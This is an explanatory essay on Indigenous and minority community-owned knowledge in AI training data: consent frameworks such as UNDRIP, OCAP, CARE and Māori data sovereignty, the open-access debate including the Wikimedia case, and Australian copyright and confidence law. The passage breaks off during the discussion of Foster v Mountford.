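# Community consent and the use of Indigenous and minority knowledge in AI models

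## What community-owned and restricted knowledge is, and how it reaches AI models

Community-owned knowledge is knowledge that a people or community regards as shared property under its own authority, whether or not the law treats it as property. It can include songs, stories, designs, ceremonies, genealogies, languages, and knowledge of plants, medicines and land. Some of it is restricted knowledge, which custom allows only certain people to hear, see or pass on. Access may depend on gender, age, initiation, family or season.

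Most writing on the subject concerns Indigenous peoples, who number more than 476 million, or about 6.2 per cent of humanity, according to a United Nations figure cited in *UN Chronicle* (Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park, 2026). No UN body has adopted an official definition of "Indigenous". *CultureStrong Platforms* (Janke, Wright and Langford, 2026) explains that the main criterion is whether a people identifies itself as Indigenous, supported by signs such as continuity with a society older than colonisation and strong ties to a territory. Ethnic and religious minorities outside that category can also hold knowledge in common, but the main frameworks in this field were not written with them in mind.

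This knowledge reaches AI models because developers train them on enormous collections of text, images, sound and video, much of it from the web. These collections can include an ethnographer's field notes or a recording of an elder, and the community concerned has seldom agreed to this. A model may then repeat, distort or imitate the material for any user who asks.

### Four kinds of material

In their white paper for Wikimedia Australia, the national chapter of the movement behind Wikipedia, Janke and her co-authors point out that some Indigenous content suits broad public sharing, while more sensitive content needs safeguards, added context or removal. Miole and Park likewise separate knowledge that needs protection, knowledge that people may share only under community protocols, and knowledge that nobody should digitise at all. It helps to distinguish four kinds of knowledge when deciding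 what may go into a model.

Secret or sacred material is closed to outsiders and often to most members of the community. Examples include a recording of a ceremony that only initiated men may attend, and a transcript of that recording. The restriction can apply even to a community member who finds such material in a library. Janke and colleagues describe a Māori contributor to Wikipedia who was researching an article on a nineteenth-century chief. She concluded that some of what she had found was *taonga*, a treasure that carries cultural responsibilities, and was not hers to publish.

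Other knowledge can be shared, but only under certain conditions. FirstVoices, an Indigenous-led language platform in British Columbia, lets each participating community keep ownership and copyright in its material and choose whether the public or only authorised members can access it. The Native BioData Consortium, on the Cheyenne River Reservation in South Dakota, similarly requires scientists who want access to research data to first get permission from the community whose data it is. Permission of this kind is given to a particular person for a particular purpose, so a learner's permission to listen to a story does not allow a company to train a model on it.

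Communities also publish some of their knowledge themselves and expect credit for it. The Atikamekw Nation in Canada, with support from Wikimedia Canada, has put more than a thousand articles, sound clips and photo descriptions in its own language on Wikimedia's platforms, in a project that began in a secondary-school classroom. Anyone may read and reuse this material, but reusers must credit the source, and AI models' answers rarely include that credit.

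Wrongly recorded or published material is material that outsiders took down or printed without proper agreement. For example, Veronika Lipphardt and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2021 that Europe's Roma people, a minority not usually classed as Indigenous, are vulnerable to poor practice in genetics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) cites their article as a sign of interest in applying Indigenous data principles more widely. The example is imperfect because genetic data is information about a people more than knowledge the people holds, but it raises the same question of who agreed to the collection. Wrongly recorded or published material can also be secret, conditional or harmless in content, so a developer has to ask how someone obtained a recording as well as what is on it.

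### From the field notebook to the training set

*AI Reflections*, from the University of British Columbia's Indigenous Initiatives, describes how this knowledge usually reaches AI models. Researchers, governments and churches collected data on Indigenous peoples without consent, did not share it back, and did not intend the communities to benefit. Others later published and digitised the results, and bots that gather training data are now likely to scrape whatever is openly accessible. The community's conditions on the use of its knowledge can be lost at every stage.

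When outsiders collected a community's knowledge, they often didn't record the conditions on its use. They wrote down oral knowledge, kept the record and decided how to describe it. Canada's Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples found in 1996 that Aboriginal people had not had a say in what information outsiders should collect, who should gather and maintain it, or who should have access. The First Nations Information Governance Centre quotes that finding in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* and names some of the studies that led to distrust of research, including a diabetes study of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona in the 1990s. Members of the tribe said that researchers had later used their blood samples for purposes they had never agreed to. People were therefore objecting to reuse beyond the original permission well before anyone trained a language model.

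Archives then kept the notebooks and tapes. Any rules that applied to them were usually written in a deposit form or reading-room policy, or remembered by a curator, and some institutions no longer know what they hold. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that New Zealand's universities lack the internal means to trace Māori research data and do not know how much of it exists. A university that does not know what it holds would struggle to warn a community before digitising a collection.

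Digitisation puts archival material online that only a few scholars might otherwise consult in a year. Janke and colleagues cite a UN Special Rapporteur's warning that open access to digitised heritage must not weaken source communities' control over it or make commercial exploitation easier. Advocates of open access respond that wide availability has public value in itself. Licences on Wikimedia's platforms are irrevocable, so a community that objects after publication cannot withdraw permission from people who have already copied the material.

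In the last stage, scraping, programs called crawlers copy web pages in bulk, and developers filter the copies into a training set. Spotted Elk reported for the news outlet Grist in August 2025 that companies train models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini on vast quantities of online text, images and video, typically without any agreement. Speech models are also trained on scraped data; OpenAI, for example, used audio from the web to train its speech recogniser, Whisper. It is harder to tell how much restricted knowledge a particular model has been trained on, because developers rarely publish their full training sets. Researchers usually have to infer it from what is online and what crawlers are known to take.

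### What a model keeps of a text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. Pre-training sets the weights. Software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words, using the same procedure for an elder's story as for a hotel review. Image and speech models learn from other kinds of prediction, but developers also train them by adjusting weights to reduce errors.

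Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. The developer may use sample answers, ratings of answers, or recordings in a language the model handles badly. Fine-tuning strongly influences how the finished product behaves, including which requests it declines, but it generally leaves in place most of what the model learned in pre-training.

To answer a user, a model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the system selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This basic process works without retrieving the original documents. A passage that appeared many times in the training data may be reproduced almost word for word. One that appeared once more often has only a slight effect on the model, and may appear mixed with other material or not at all. Many products now also search the web and give the model the pages they find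 while it answers, so a notice on a page can at least reach the model along with the text.

An archive's website might carry the transcript of a story with a note that people may tell it only in winter. The developer's cleaning software may delete the note along with the menus and other surrounding text. If the note survives, the model is trained to predict its words just as it is trained to predict the story's. This adjusts the same weights but creates no rule that restricts the story to winter. When someone asks for the story in summer, nothing in the model's calculation checks the season or the asker's age, gender or standing in the community, which an elder would consider before telling it.

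Often no one had recorded the conditions for sharing the knowledge in the first place. Janke and colleagues cite Johanna Funk and Kathy Guthadjaka, who observe that digital platforms tend to treat knowledge as separate, transferable units, whereas many Indigenous systems tie it to relationships, places and responsibilities. A text file has no obvious place to record a condition that depends on who is sharing the knowledge and with whom.

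A model can learn from other texts that a type of knowledge is restricted, and fine-tuning can make it cautious about the topic. But clever rewording may get around that caution, so it is a weaker safeguard than an archivist's locked cabinet. Deleting a restricted story after training is also difficult, because the developer has no index showing which weights came from which page. If the model has open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, the developer cannot recall the copies.

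### The frameworks for those who hold data

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is the broadest of the texts in use. The General Assembly adopted it in 2007 with 144 states in favour. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but have since endorsed it. Article 31 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, and the intellectual property in them. These include oral traditions, literatures, designs, medicines and performing arts, with no exception for material already in print. States must take effective measures, together with Indigenous peoples, to recognise and protect these rights.

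People often cite Article 32 on consent. It requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their free and informed consent before approving any project that affects their lands, territories and other resources. Janke and colleagues summarise it as covering cultural interests too, but the article mentions culture only among the harms that states should mitigate. Article 11 is more relevant to scraped archives. It requires states to provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without free, prior and informed consent or in violation of a people's laws, traditions and customs. Both articles set out duties for states, so a company that wants to honour the Declaration has to apply those duties to itself and, for Article 32, to data instead of land. That is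 a reasonable reading of the Declaration's purpose, but it goes beyond the text.

Free, prior and informed consent means agreement that a people gives without pressure, before the activity starts and with the facts known, through its own representative institutions. The fullest account of the three adjectives is the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by a body that advises the UN Human Rights Council:

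- *Free* rules out intimidation, coercion and manipulation. The people also chooses who represents it, helps to set the process, and need not continue.
- *Prior* means as early as possible, while a project is still taking shape and before any decision lets it proceed, with time for the people to reach its own decision.
- *Informed* means accurate information in a language and form that the people understands, covering the project's nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope, the reasons for it, and its possible harms and benefits.

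A developer who has already trained on an archive can no longer obtain prior consent for that training. The training is also hard to reverse, because the developer can delete the files but often has no reliable way to undo their effect on the model. According to the Expert Mechanism, the right to give or withhold consent is collective and individual members cannot exercise it, so one speaker's signature does not establish the community's consent.

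OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession, began in 1998 in the steering committee of a First Nations and Inuit health survey in Canada. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre, ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information. Control covers a whole research project, from planning to managing the results. Access means that whoever holds information about First Nations must let them see it, wherever it is kept, and respect their decisions about who else may see it. Possession is physical control of the data, which lets a community enforce its ownership. The Centre stresses that these are First Nations principles, not general Indigenous ones, and that each First Nation may interpret them in its own way. A developer therefore cannot satisfy OCAP once for all of Canada, and cannot cite it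 for Māori recordings.

The CARE Principles came out of an argument about open science. In *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) proposed that research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, so that both people and machines could build on it. FAIR concerns the data itself, and Brown and colleagues stress that it requires clear conditions of access, not that all data be open. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, drafted at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018, objects that such principles make sharing easier while ignoring differences of power and the history behind the data. CARE adds collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and is meant to work alongside FAIR.

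*Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2022) sets out what data holders should do. They should make sure that Indigenous communities share equitably in any value that comes from the data, respect the communities' authority over it, and publish evidence of how they use it and who gains. They should judge harm from the standpoint of the people concerned. The provision on metadata, the descriptive record that accompanies a file, applies almost directly to training sets. Metadata should state the data's provenance and purpose and any limits on later use, including limits of consent. One way to do this is with Traditional Knowledge Labels, tags that communities use to state their rules. CARE also refers to both collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent, whereas the Expert Mechanism regards the right as collective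 only.

In 2025 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance clarified that CARE is a minimum standard, that a community's own rules take priority where they exist, and that the principles cover data collected in the past. The last of these is probably the most demanding for a developer that still holds an old web scrape.

Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, has set out six principles of Māori data sovereignty. The table shows what each one means in practice for a data holder, based on the summary by Brown and colleagues.

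| Principle | What a holder of Māori data should do |
|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Leave decisions about collection, access, use and interpretation to Māori |
| Whakapapa (connections) | Preserve the links between the data and the people, places and knowledge it comes from |
| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | Stay accountable to the communities concerned through a continuing relationship |
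| Kotahitanga (collective benefit) | Use the data to advance shared Māori aims and wellbeing |
| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Treat the data in ways that protect the *mana* (respect) due to people, communities and environments |
| Kaitiakitanga (stewardship) | Care for the data over generations, beyond simply owning it |

Ordinary pre-training is hardest to square with whakapapa, since it separates what a text says from any record of whom it came from.

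The four frameworks were originally written with states, survey teams and research repositories in mind, not generative models, and all predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Others have started to adapt them to AI. Māori researchers reworked the six principles for algorithmic systems in 2024. *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a resolution passed by the chiefs of the Assembly of First Nations in December 2025, calls for strict Canadian rules on First Nations data in AI, in line with OCAP, with transparency about how developers build their systems and compensation for the use of data and knowledge. Provenance records and benefit-sharing can be applied to models fairly easily. Possession is harder to apply, because a company can return every recording it took and still keep a model trained on them.

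## Whether public availability counts as permission

A crawler can copy only what someone has already put online, so a developer who trains on scraped pages is in effect treating publication as permission. Janke, Wright and Langford (2026), in *Wikimedia Australia ICIP and IDSov Guide*, give an example of how this can go wrong. An Aboriginal Elder tells a sacred story that has been part of the community for generations. A linguist writes it down and so becomes the copyright holder. Seventy years after the linguist's death the copyright runs out and anyone may lawfully reprint the story, although the community never agreed to this and its rules about who may tell the story have not changed. (The abbreviations in the guide's title stand for Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property and for Indigenous Data Sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about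 or from their people, lands, languages and cultures.)

Supporters of community authority conclude that outsiders should not use a community's story even when it is publicly available. Supporters of open access think published knowledge belongs to everyone, and they have better reasons than developers' convenience.

### The argument for community authority

The argument has four premises:

1. Authority over community-owned knowledge belongs to the community, which exercises it through its own rules.
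2. Someone without that authority cannot give it up on the community's behalf, so publication by an outsider does not waive it.
3. Outsiders published much of what is now online, and they often obtained it through coercion, misrepresentation or a breach of confidence.
4. Training a model does harm that publication did not.

If the list's claims about authority, waiver and collection are right, a public page is no evidence that the community agreed. The claim about new harm extends the argument to pages that a community published itself, such as the Atikamekw articles on Wikipedia. People who publish for readers have not necessarily agreed to let their words be used to train AI models.

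Janke and colleagues cite Alexander Flor of the University of the Philippines, who points out that Elders, healers and other custodians often decide who may share knowledge, and when and how. Australia alone has more than 250 Indigenous communities, and the rules for sharing can differ between clans and families within a single community.

It is harder to show that outsiders ought to follow these rules. The argument usually rests on self-determination. In *Indigenous data stewardship stands against extractivist AI*, an interview with Bhattacharjee, David Gaertner of the University of British Columbia draws on Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux scholar who understood sovereignty as cultural integrity, self-determination and non-interference. On this view, a people governs its knowledge as part of governing itself, whether or not the knowledge is property under another country's law. Deloria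 hoped that technology would return knowledge to communities and renew the connections between data, stories, places and people.

The premise about waiver is that an anthropologist cannot release a people's restricted knowledge by printing it, just as a lodger cannot sell the house. A well-known case is Charles Mountford's book *Nomads of the Australian Desert* (1976). During fieldwork in the 1940s, Pitjantjatjara men had told Mountford in confidence things that only men may know. They strongly opposed the book, and a court restricted it in the Northern Territory. It is out of print, but second-hand copies are still for sale and libraries still hold it, many with a warning. Janke and colleagues conclude that earlier publication may reduce the legal risk of using such material but does not remove the cultural risk. The facts of the Mountford case are unusually clear because men from the community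 could object at the time. With an older monograph, there may be nobody left who knows what the author promised.

*Wikimedia Australia and First Nations Metadata* (Thorpe, Sentance and Booker, 2023), by three Aboriginal researchers with long experience in libraries and museums, connects the problem to how those institutions built their collections. It notes that collectors gathered some of the historical material without free, prior and informed consent, as part of colonisation. It also cites Ambelin Kwaymullina, a Palyku writer and legal scholar, who observed that Western research presents Indigenous peoples as the known but never the knowers. Nobody has counted how much of the published record was gathered without consent, and some elders chose to work with linguists so that a record would survive them. But the argument against treating public availability as permission doesn't depend on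 that count, because a developer usually cannot tell from a web page whether people consented.

A model can cause new harms by bringing knowledge from a book held in a few libraries to millions of users, or by separating a story from the people and place that give it meaning. Gaertner argues that training strips writing of these connections and turns it into a commodity. He also thinks that "openness", though well intended, can strengthen colonial patterns.

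In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reports on a workshop by the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who compares today's data and AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, the principle by which European powers claimed other peoples' lands. Colonisers surveyed, mapped and took Māori land, and its value went elsewhere. Craig expects technology companies to do the same with data and then "sell it back to our own people" as answers about their own knowledge and genealogy. She describes information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, which people should look after rather than own. She and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in Wairarapa, are considering how to bring back data about their land and water and host it at the marae.

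These harms vary from text to text. The harm of scale is greatest when many sites have copied a story or when a chatbot fetches the page while answering. The harm of resale occurs even if the model never repeats the text, because the company profits from its training data as a whole. A single community's texts contribute a tiny part of that profit for a general model, but they could account for most of the value of a product built for the community's own language.

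### The argument for open access

The anthropologist Michael F. Brown (1998) set out many of the objections in *Can Culture Be Copyrighted?*, before anyone was training large language models. He began with an article in an archivists' newsletter about drawings of Navajo dry paintings that staff at Harvard's Peabody Museum had found in its collection. He saw the article as a sign of a change that could transform anthropology. Brown accepted that digital technology had made it much easier for companies to profit from Indigenous knowledge, but he doubted the remedy that some lawyers and activists proposed, which was to give Indigenous peoples perpetual copyright in ideas as well as in particular expressions of them.

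Brown thought special rights of this kind would shrink a public domain already under threat. He also doubted that a democracy of many cultures could sustain them, or that copyright was a good way to make people respect one another's traditions. One of his examples was a 1995 declaration in which a group of Apache tribes claimed exclusive control over Apache cultural property. They defined this to include images, texts, stories, customs and ideas, even in outsiders' accounts of Apache life. Read literally, the declaration would have required a historian to get permission to describe a treaty negotiation.

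The main reason for saying that nobody owns facts is that a group that owned one, such as the fact that a massacre took place or that a language has four genders, could stop other people from saying something true. Ownership is even harder to justify for languages, because no one invented them, every speaker changes them a little, and neighbouring peoples sometimes share one. If a language had an owner, a poet who had fallen out with the community's leaders might need their permission to write in it. Janke and colleagues list languages among the things over which Indigenous peoples have rights, but in practice the disputes tend to be over recordings, dictionaries and commercial tools, and a community can have a say over those without owning the grammar.

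Open knowledge also serves members of the community. Governments took many Indigenous children from their families, and those children's descendants may not know which community to ask or have any standing there. A public page may be their only access to its knowledge. Open knowledge can also reduce prejudice among outsiders. Active History's *Indigenous histories on Wikipedia* (2020) argues that greater awareness of Indigenous histories helps to reduce stereotypes, and that many related topics still have no Wikipedia entry. It reports an overwhelming response when Indigenous Twitter users were asked which topics they wanted to see.

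A council that can decide who may describe the community can also block accounts of a disputed election, violence against women or its own dealings with a mining company. Few people would trust a government with that power over its critics, and it is not obvious why a small community's leaders should be more trustworthy. Supporters of community authority can reply that restrictions on ceremony do not extend to politics. That is true of many customs, but a claim as broad as the Apache one would cover politics too.

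In *Who Owns Native Culture?* (2003), Brown examined disputes including a lawsuit that an Aboriginal artist and a clan leader brought against a textile firm over sacred art, and American Indian tribes' efforts to control early photographs and sound recordings. He found real injustice, but also a tendency among advocates to copy the privatising logic of large corporations. He favoured protecting heritage without blocking open communication. His position is less opposed to community authority than the title of his 1998 essay suggests. He objected chiefly to a general property right and did not claim that every published text is free for any use.

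In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) describe a Meta system that transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no such system had covered before. They acknowledge that building tools without a community's involvement can be extractive, and that this worry has kept some researchers away from small languages altogether. But they regard staying away as a decision too, one that "deepens digital divides".

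Keren and colleagues reason that many small languages are mainly oral, so without speech recognition, recordings of folktales and political speeches are hard to search, even for the speakers' own descendants. Speakers also go without dictation, subtitles and voice-based accessibility tools. Younger people may then turn to a dominant language that has these things, which further weakens their own. This last step is the least certain, because the researchers cite it as a risk and did not measure it.

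The argument gives a good reason to build speech tools, but it does not show that a developer may build them without asking. Meta itself worked with local organisations and paid speakers for some of its recordings, and also used public datasets. A community that refuses may lose something, but its members would bear the loss and are well placed to judge whether refusing is worth it. The argument is stronger where a language's speakers are scattered and no body could answer a request, because a strict rule of asking first would leave those speakers out though they never chose this.

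### Does information want to be free?

Supporters of open access have often relied on a slogan from 1980s computing, "information wants to be free." Thorpe and colleagues credit Kimberly Christen, a scholar at Washington State University, with directly challenging it in 2012. Christen replied that information does not want anything. People decide how it circulates, and they have often made that decision for Indigenous knowledge without the people it came from. Calling openness the natural state of information overlooks that history and makes any restriction look like interference.

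Christen also had a working alternative in Mukurtu, a digital archive that she and Jane Anderson of New York University created in 2007 with the Warumungu community in Australia's Northern Territory. The name is the Warumungu word for a dilly bag, a woven bag that here stands for a safe keeping place. Communities that use Mukurtu set their own terms for managing and sharing what is in it. The software is open source, so any community can adopt it, and Indigenous groups far from the Northern Territory now use it. A community can therefore restrict an archive's contents even though the code is open, which makes it hard to argue that a digital archive must be wholly open to be useful.

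Christen's argument is a better reply to the slogan than to Brown. An archive like Mukurtu lets a community govern the copies in the archive, and Brown did not object to that. He was concerned about rules that would bind everyone else. Mukurtu does not control copies that are already on other websites or in training sets, and for those copies Christen's argument is an appeal to the people who hold them.

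### The debate at Wikimedia

Wikimedia is a useful test because its openness is deliberate. Material on Wikipedia, the media library Wikimedia Commons and the database Wikidata comes with legal permission to reuse it, which a scraped blog may not have. Wikimedia Australia's *Respecting First Nations knowledge on Wikimedia platforms* (2026) notes that many language models use Wikimedia content as training data or as a source of knowledge.

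Wikimedia Australia commissioned two studies of how this openness affects First Nations people. Thorpe and colleagues wrote the discussion paper for the first. They reviewed the literature, found little on the subject, and held yarning sessions (research through conversation) among themselves. They concluded that Wikimedia's categories and descriptions often repeat outdated or insulting terms, which other platforms then spread, for example through Google's search boxes. They recommended that Indigenous people lead the work of describing and annotating material about their communities. The paper is based on the professional experience of three specialists, so it explains the problem well but cannot show how common it is among users.

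*I really like Wikipedia, but I don't trust it* (Carlson and Rana, 2024) reports the views of 34 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, gathered through interviews, yarning circles and an online survey. All of them had used Wikipedia as readers or editors, so the study did not include anyone who had never used it.

Participants in Spry's (2024) *First Nations Focus Group Report* gave support to both sides. Many valued Wikipedia as a source on their own and other cultures, and some had connected with their culture through a simple online search. One participant tracing family history had relied mainly on Australia's national Indigenous research institute but still found Wikipedia useful. Participants also reported racism, errors and gaps. Non-Indigenous editors sometimes repeated false claims from old academic books, believing them to be true, while oral histories counted for little.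 One participant thought Wikipedia had "the potential to disrupt colonial modes of production" and also to perpetuate them.

Carlson and Rana called for a paid First Nations advisory board, training and paid work for First Nations editors, and action on racist or incorrect content on Wikipedia. According to Janke and colleagues, Carlson and Rana's report also recommended a review of the open editing of Indigenous content. It did not recommend removing Indigenous topics from the site. Most of the proposals would bring more Indigenous people and sources into an open encyclopaedia, and only the review might lead to limits on who can edit.

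Janke and her co-authors then published the guide and the white paper *CultureStrong Platforms* in July 2026. They ask editors to begin with the question "Who has the cultural authority to tell this story?" They call a source CultureStrong if Indigenous people led its creation, had real authority over it and gave informed consent. The guide also sorts content by risk, as the table shows.

| Risk | Kind of material | Examples from the guide |
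|---|---|---|
| Lower | General content with no restricted or sensitive element | Photographs of players during a football match |
| Medium | Cultural knowledge and expression that is not sensitive | A Welcome to Country ceremony; traditional art on a team's uniforms |
| High | Culturally sensitive material | Images of people who have died; accounts of children taken from their families |
| Very high | Secret or sacred material | Knowledge reserved for men or for women; material of unknown origin |
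| Very high | Offensive material | Slurs, caricatures and deepfakes; older anthropological and government reports |

The table is helpful for an editor who has never thought about the subject, but parts of it are very cautious. In the guide's example, a photographer at a football match decides to upload nothing at medium risk or above, which rules out pictures of the Welcome to Country. Hosts perform that ceremony in front of a crowd, although they may not expect a stranger to license pictures of it to the whole world. Listing old government reports as very high risk is also awkward, because historians need them to prove what governments did. An editor should read the table alongside the guide's statement elsewhere that age alone does not make a source offensive.

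Wikimedia Australia has adopted the guide for its board, staff and funded projects but only recommends it to volunteer editors. The white paper calls for a fuller protocol based on consultation with communities across Australia. It also lists changes for the wider Wikimedia movement to discuss, including warning banners, a way to flag or remove sensitive material, a larger Indigenous role in settling disputes, and removing Creative Commons licences from Indigenous content. In October 2026, Wikimedia Australia began a second phase with Janke's firm to produce a list of assessed sources, decision trees and online training.

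The proposals conflict with Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources, which favour published work, especially by academic presses and major news organisations, so that readers can check any claim. Thorpe and colleagues use the story of Eliza Fraser to illustrate how sources that look authoritative can mislead. Fraser, a settler shipwrecked on the island of K'gari in 1836, claimed that Butchulla people had captured her, and she portrayed them as savage cannibals. According to the legal scholar Larissa Behrendt, they had rescued her. Fraser's story became famous, encouraged violence against the Butchulla, and was still the basis for a film in 1976.

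In a more everyday example from the guide, a community's Wikipedia page relies on a 1930s anthropologist whom the community has long criticised. The community has published corrections in the words of its Elders, but these would not ordinarily count as reliable because they are self-published. An editor can sometimes cite another source instead. In another of the guide's examples, an editor finds an activist's account in a family video on social media, then looks for a newspaper report that supports it and cites that.

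There is a good reason for the rules, however, because Wikipedia's editors are often anonymous and nobody can confirm that a user who claims to speak for Elders does so. Most readers also cannot check an oral source that only some people are allowed to hear. Wikipedia could still accept more community publications without giving up verification, since readers can look up a published booklet by named Elders. That change would make the encyclopaedia more open to Indigenous authors, and supporters of open access have little reason to oppose it.

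The conflict over licences is harder to resolve. Wikimedia Commons accepts only media that are freely licensed or in the public domain. A community that wants continuing control would need a licence with conditions, and Commons would reject material under such a licence. Because free licences are irrevocable, a community has effective control only before anyone uploads the material. The white paper acknowledges that current policies and technology do not allow some of what it recommends.

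Communities and their allies have drawn different conclusions from this. Stuart Yeates, a non-Māori editor who once promoted the Māori-language Wikipedia, wrote in 2026 that the platform does not suit Māori knowledge and that any such work has "got to be Māori-led". In Western Australia, by contrast, the Noongar educator Len Collard led Noongarpedia, a Wikipedia project in the Noongar language. Mapuche students and scholars in Chile wrote more than 500 entries in their language from 2011, but their edition never left Wikimedia's trial area. Wikimedia Chile now works with Mapuche educators and journalists on what they want from the project.

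Some Wikipedia editors ask permission even where the rules do not require it. Janke and colleagues describe a project at the University of British Columbia whose organisers contacted living Indigenous writers before creating or expanding their biographies, and let those who wished review the text first. This was courteous and probably caught mistakes, but it was in tension with Wikipedia's policy on conflicts of interest, because a biography approved by its subject is less independent. The practice would be a poor model for articles about politicians, Indigenous or not.

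### Where the two sides agree and where they part

The two sides largely agree about several kinds of material. Neither thinks that an outsider may break into a closed archive to publish secret or sacred material that has never been public. Both accept ordinary public information about public figures, organisations and events. Dalhousie University's *Dal Libraries edit‑a‑thon fills gaps on Wikipedia about Mi'kmaw people and places* (2024) describes an event where participants learned to stick to such information and leave out traditional knowledge and sensitive or sacred community matters. They worked on articles about a fiddler, an artist, an activist and a grand chief. Both sides also welcome the reuse, with credit, of material that a community has chosen to publish for everyone, and both want editors to correct racist and false content.

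Even the guide treats wide publication without any reported complaint as a sign of lower risk, so long as the content is not itself cultural knowledge. There are also disputes about plain facts. wikihistories' *How Australian places are represented on Wikipedia* identifies First Nations place names as one of the most contentious subjects in articles on Australian places. Those names are public, and the dispute is over whether to include them at all, not over permission.

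The disagreement begins with whether a group can hold rights that bind outsiders. Brown asked how a democracy could impose a community's customs on people who had never joined it or agreed to them. Supporters of community authority answer that nobody agrees individually to most of the rules they live under, and that colonisers imposed their own law on Indigenous peoples without asking. On an intermediate view, outsiders owe a community's wishes serious respect but need not treat them as law. A developer would have to accept a refusal if the community has authority, but could weigh it against the benefits of training if the community is owed only respect. Companies that make this judgment themselves will tend to decide in their own favour.

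The sides also disagree about whether past disclosure ends a restriction. Supporters of open access argue that knowledge already made public is no longer secret, and that if careful people avoid it, only careless people will use it. The other side sees the restriction as a duty about who may hear and pass on the knowledge, so each new copy is another breach. Similarly, if a hospital leaked a patient's file, most people would still think it wrong for a newspaper to reprint it, even if anyone could find it. This comparison supports the community's view when the knowledge is sensitive and the leak is small. It is less persuasive for a story that has been in schoolbooks for a century, because leaving it out of a training set would protect very little.

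Finally, they disagree about whether learning from a text is a use of it. Developers often compare training to reading. A student needs no one's permission to read a library book, learn from it and earn a living from what she has learned. The comparison is reasonable for a public article about a fiddler, although a student does not answer questions for millions of people at once. For restricted knowledge, the comparison works against the developer, because custom controls who may learn it, and a student who was not entitled to the knowledge would have no right to read the book either.

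## What the law requires of a developer

Training an AI model involves copying data, and copyright law regulates copying. A developer who wants to use a recording of community-owned knowledge therefore usually starts by asking who holds the copyright, and this is rarely the community.

### Why copyright fits badly

Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy and publish it for a limited time. It protects a particular form of words, sounds or images, not the knowledge they express. It also requires an identifiable author and, in countries such as Australia and the United States, a work fixed in writing, a recording or another lasting form. An inherited story is hard to protect under these rules because nobody knows who first told it, each teller changes it a little, and any copyright an ancestor might have held would have expired long ago.

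Communities in Australia cannot claim copyright as a group. The Federal Court explained why in *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998). The Copyright Act makes the author the owner, and joint authors must each contribute skill and labour to the work itself. Elders do not become co-authors by teaching an artist a design and allowing its use. Justice von Doussa thought English common law might have recognised Aboriginal collective ownership in 1788, when it gave authors perpetual property in unpublished works. But legislation abolished that common-law right in the early twentieth century, and copyright in Australia now exists only under the Act.

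Suppose that in 1965 a university linguist recorded an elder in the Northern Territory telling an inherited story and singing an old song. An archive later put the tape online with the linguist's transcript and translation. Australian law would probably divide the rights as follows.

| Part of the material | Likely holder of the right | What the community gets |
|---|---|---|
| The inherited story and song | Nobody | Nothing |
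| The elder's own wording | The elder, if it was original enough, then the heirs until 70 years after the elder's death | Nothing as a group, though some heirs may be members |
| The sound recording | Whoever owned the tape at the time, usually the linguist or the university, in general for 70 years | Nothing, unless the holder transfers the right |
| The transcript and translation | The linguist or the university, until 70 years after the linguist's death | Nothing, unless the holder transfers the right |
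| The performance | The elder, but only to a limited extent, because Australia had no performers' rights until 1989 | Nothing as a group |
| The tape as an object | The archive | Whatever the archive agreed to when it took the tape |

A developer could clear most of these rights with one licence from the university, without speaking to the community. Authors also have moral rights to be credited and to object to derogatory treatment of their work, but only individuals hold them. The Australian government announced a communal version in 2003 but had not introduced it when the legal database AustLII published *Copyright and other protections*.

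Copyright works better for a community whose artist is alive and holds the rights. In a 1994 case about carpets that copied Aboriginal paintings, the court awarded $188,000, partly for personal hurt and cultural harm. According to AustLII, the judge recognised that the misuse could damage the artists' standing in their communities even though they had not authorised it. The court made a single award to the group so that the artists could share it following their own customs.

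### The Mountford case and breach of confidence

Common-law courts can also stop people from using information they received in confidence, whether or not anyone holds copyright in it. Pitjantjatjara men relied on this in *Foster v Mountford* (1976) to challenge the book in which Charles Mountford printed what they had told him in confidence. According to Wikipedia's *Charles P. Mountford*, members of the Pitjantjatjara Council sought an *ex parte* injunction, which a judge can grant without hearing the other side.

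Justice Muirhead granted the injunction. He accepted that women, children and uninitiated men might learn the secrets from the book, and that this could damage the community in ways money would not repair. In *Foster v Mountford*, Antons (2024) calls the ruling a landmark, as the first Australian decision to take account of Aboriginal customary rights to secrecy. The men did not have to prove who had created the knowledge or when, and a duty of confidence has no fixed expiry date.

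The ruling has limits as a precedent. Muirhead made it before any full trial, so he did not finally decide the men's claim, and his order covered only the Northern Territory.

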